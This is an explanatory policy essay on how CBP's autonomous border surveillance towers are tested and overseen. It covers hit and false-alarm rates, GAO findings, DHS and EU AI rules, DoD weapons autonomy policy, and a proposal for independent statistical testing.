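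There is a reasonable case for requiring autonomy, because autonomous systems may need fewer people to monitor them, as CBP said it expected in 2022, according to Washington Technology. But the number of people needed depends on the false-alarm rate, which the law leaves out. In the first section's example, one classifier required 34 minutes of checking a day at a high threshold and 34 hours at a low one, and both settings could meet the legal definition.

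Most public information about CBP's acceptance tests comes from the companies that passed them. In July 2025, CBP confirmed to The Intercept that Anduril was the only approved tower vendor. Anduril said its 80-foot long-range tower had passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024, and that it then expanded the team refining the tower's autonomous capability (HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*). GDIT announced in April 2026 that CBP had certified its towers too (IC News' *GDIT's autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*). Neither company's announcement gives a hit rate, the number of false alarms per day or the number of trials.

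Each label that recognition software assigns needs its own error rate, since a classifier that is excellent at separating people from cows may still be poor at telling rifles from walking sticks. GDIT vice president Mike Wagner told Defense One, in an article that Washington Technology carried, that the company's software had learned to recognise a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle and a person with a backpack that might hold contraband. He also said that the company could validate new technology itself and then deploy it in the field. A tower may therefore run different software a year after it was accepted, and its old test result may no longer apply.

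### GAO's review of the tower programme

GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (June 2026) describes the measures that CBP does use. The November 2021 requirements document for the towers lists three key performance parameters: detection, availability and data transmission. The older towers met all three. Testing for future deployments had not begun, although CBP plans to nearly triple the number of towers.

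The three parameters do not include false alarms, unless CBP counts them under detection. The detection parameter may not be a hit rate either. GAO's example of such a parameter for a surveillance system is detection range, and a tower can detect people at the required distance while missing one in five of them.

The availability result should also be read with caution because, according to the memo leaked in 2024, about a third of one group of towers did not work properly. CBP may have set a low standard for availability, or tested the towers before they aged. CBP officials told GAO that availability had improved since February 2025, thanks to spare parts and new equipment.

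As of September 2025, the programme had operated for three years without an approved baseline, the agreement that sets a programme's goals for cost, schedule and performance. CBP officials blamed fluctuating funding and orders to buy particular towers, and expected approval by January 2026. When a programme breaches its baseline, DHS policy requires an explanation and a plan to fix the problem, but this requirement can't apply to a programme that has no baseline.

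GAO does not accuse CBP of violating the policy. It lists the towers among eight programmes that had not reached the stage at which DHS requires a baseline, so the programme lacked performance goals. Yet CBP already had hundreds of towers in service, and GAO records that the programme had achieved the milestone for full deployment because CBP had put up all the towers approved earlier.

DHS has a policy that would produce better evidence. Its test instruction of November 2024 assigns operational testing to agents who are independent of the programme, the developer and the end user. These agents judge how well a system works in a realistic environment. CBP is the end user of the towers, so its own acceptance test does not meet that description.

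Sensors need to be tested in realistic conditions. FedScoop's *CBP ramps up surveillance tech without much-needed IT personnel, GAO says* describes another GAO audit, which found that some automated sensors on the northern border were not built for cold weather. Agents could not get data from them while the ground was frozen, a problem that a test in Arizona would not have revealed.

In October 2025, DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its major purchases, saying this would reduce redundancy. In January 2026, officials still could not tell GAO which office would decide whether a programme had breached its baseline. By May, DHS was setting up a new division to do part of the work. GAO does not report any effect on tower tests, but officials in a cybersecurity programme said the dissolution and a lapse in government funding had postponed their operational testing, with no new date.

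### Why DHS says detection does not affect rights

DHS publishes an inventory of its uses of AI. In the 2024 inventory, DHS recorded whether each use might affect the public's safety or rights and, if so, gave more information about its risks and safeguards (DHS, 2025). This classification therefore determined both how carefully DHS had to manage a system and how much the public learned about it.

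DHS policy did not treat detection towers as "rights-impacting", according to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border*, because they only detect, unlike systems such as face recognition, which identify people. EFF responds that the towers can take high-resolution images, which the government could analyse later.

The spending law's requirement that towers "identify" items does not directly contradict DHS. In that clause, "identify" can mean recognizing that an object is a person, whereas DHS is concerned with establishing who the person is. But an agent can stop or arrest someone the software has not identified by name, so the system could still affect people's rights without establishing who they are.

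The legal dispute is about the phrase "a principal basis". Under the earlier federal rule, an AI system affected rights or safety if its output served as a principal basis for certain decisions. Just Security argues that an output can be *a* principal basis without being the main reason for a decision. It says DHS often seems to have concluded that a tool does not affect rights if a human reviews its output, and gives the example of the CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles.

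Human review can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because a miss produces no alert to review. If a tower raises no alert for a person dying of heat, the missing alert is practically the whole basis for not sending help. DHS's reasoning is therefore much stronger for wrongful stops than for missed rescues.

The current federal rule uses a single category, high-impact AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the White House budget office's definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". If DHS applies its earlier reasoning to this definition, the towers remain outside the category.

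If the towers were classed as high-impact, DHS would have to test them before deployment, assess their impact, monitor for harm, train staff, and provide fail-safes and a way to appeal, according to FedScoop. The rule presumes that some uses are high-impact but lets agencies exempt them, and FedScoop reports that DHS appears to use this exemption heavily. Tech Policy Press found that, under the earlier rule, the department often certified its own compliance instead of using a third party. High-impact status would therefore make a field test more likely, but would not guarantee an independent one.

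### When a sensor is connected to a gun

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in the American military's weapons. It does not bind Israel, South Korea or the US Department of Homeland Security, which is outside the Department of Defense. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how many people or seconds that takes.

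The directive's testing requirements are more demanding than the tower law's. The services must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. They must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and retest when changes to the system require it. But the directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken identification and does not require the services to publish their results.

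The strictest procedure is a review by senior defence officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. It applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A gun station that only fires at targets an operator has selected is normally exempt, even if software finds the people, tracks them and aims the gun. Going by Defense Update's description, an American version of Israel's See-Shoot would probably not need the senior review, but it would still need the ordinary testing.

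The exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode in which it is designed to work autonomously. South Korea's SGR-A1 robot may have such a mode, though its ability to fire by itself is disputed. If it does, an American version would need the review even if soldiers always kept the mode switched off. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, but only when they target equipment such as drones and missiles, not people.

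The boundary makes sense if the main danger is a machine killing without a human decision. It is less useful against automation bias, because a gun station stays exempt even if its operator approves every target the software marks.

### Border police and armies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on a list of high-risk uses. For border control, the list includes systems that authorities use for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except for checks of travel documents. Because "detecting" is listed separately, the plain wording covers a tower that recognises a human shape without identifying the person, but not a system that detects only drones.

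A manufacturer might still claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example by arguing that its system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This resembles DHS's argument about human review and has the same weakness, since the system doesn't refer the people it misses to a human.

The manufacturer of a system covered by the Act must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The manufacturer must also collect performance data after the sale. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, and manufacturers of border systems can generally assess their own compliance.

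Under the EU AI Act, the instructions for most high-risk systems, which include accuracy figures, go into a public EU database. Border control systems are an exception and are registered in a section closed to the public. A border force should therefore receive accuracy figures that residents and journalists cannot see.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a tower that border police use to find migrants, but not the same tower if an army uses it only to watch for an invasion. When a government sends soldiers to stop migrants, it is hard to say which purpose the tower serves.

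These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Secrecy and independent testing

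Border forces have a good reason not to publish all their error rates, because a smuggler who knew which towers missed the most people, and in what weather, could choose his route accordingly. Washington Technology describes a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that towers in certain places made arrests harder because people went out of their way to avoid them.

Keeping test results secret works best against people who cross only once. A smuggling organisation can learn from its own successes and failures, and Hamas tested explosives on the Gaza fence before it attacked. The people who pay for the towers or live near them are the least able to estimate the error rates. Without the test results, the public has only the favourable claims that vendors publish about range and recognition.

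*Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that Josh Sewell of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense called for more "robust evaluation" of border technology. He also said the spending lacked oversight, which CBP denied. Independent evaluation does not require full publication, because testers could publish only totals and give the detailed results to CBP, the DHS inspector general, GAO and the responsible committees of Congress.

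Suppose independent testers choose 80 of the 803 towers at random and stage ten crossings at each, varying the time of day and the way people move. If the towers detect 720 of the 800 crossings, the estimated hit rate is 90%. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points if the result of each crossing is independent of the others, and about 7 if each tower tends to detect all ten of its crossings or miss them all. Either margin is small enough for Congress to judge whether the towers broadly work.

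Readers could learn almost nothing about any particular tower from the published 90%. The testers would know little more, because even ten detections in ten trials at a tower show only, with 95% confidence, that its hit rate is at least 74%. They could run more trials at towers that did badly and keep those results confidential while CBP made repairs.

The public part should include four other figures: false alerts per tower per day, the share of alerts whose cause nobody established, the share that agents checked within a set time, and the share of towers that were working. The share of unexplained alerts is needed because agents left 62% of southwestern sensor alerts unexplained in 2005, which made it impossible to determine precision. CBP could publish the figures once a year, after a delay, and test again after any major change to the classifier.

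Publishing a very low national hit rate might encourage people to cross. In that case, CBP could publish only whether the towers met a standard announced in advance and give the exact figure to the overseers. This would conceal less than the present arrangement, and Congress would know how many people the towers miss before it paid for 1,497 more towers.
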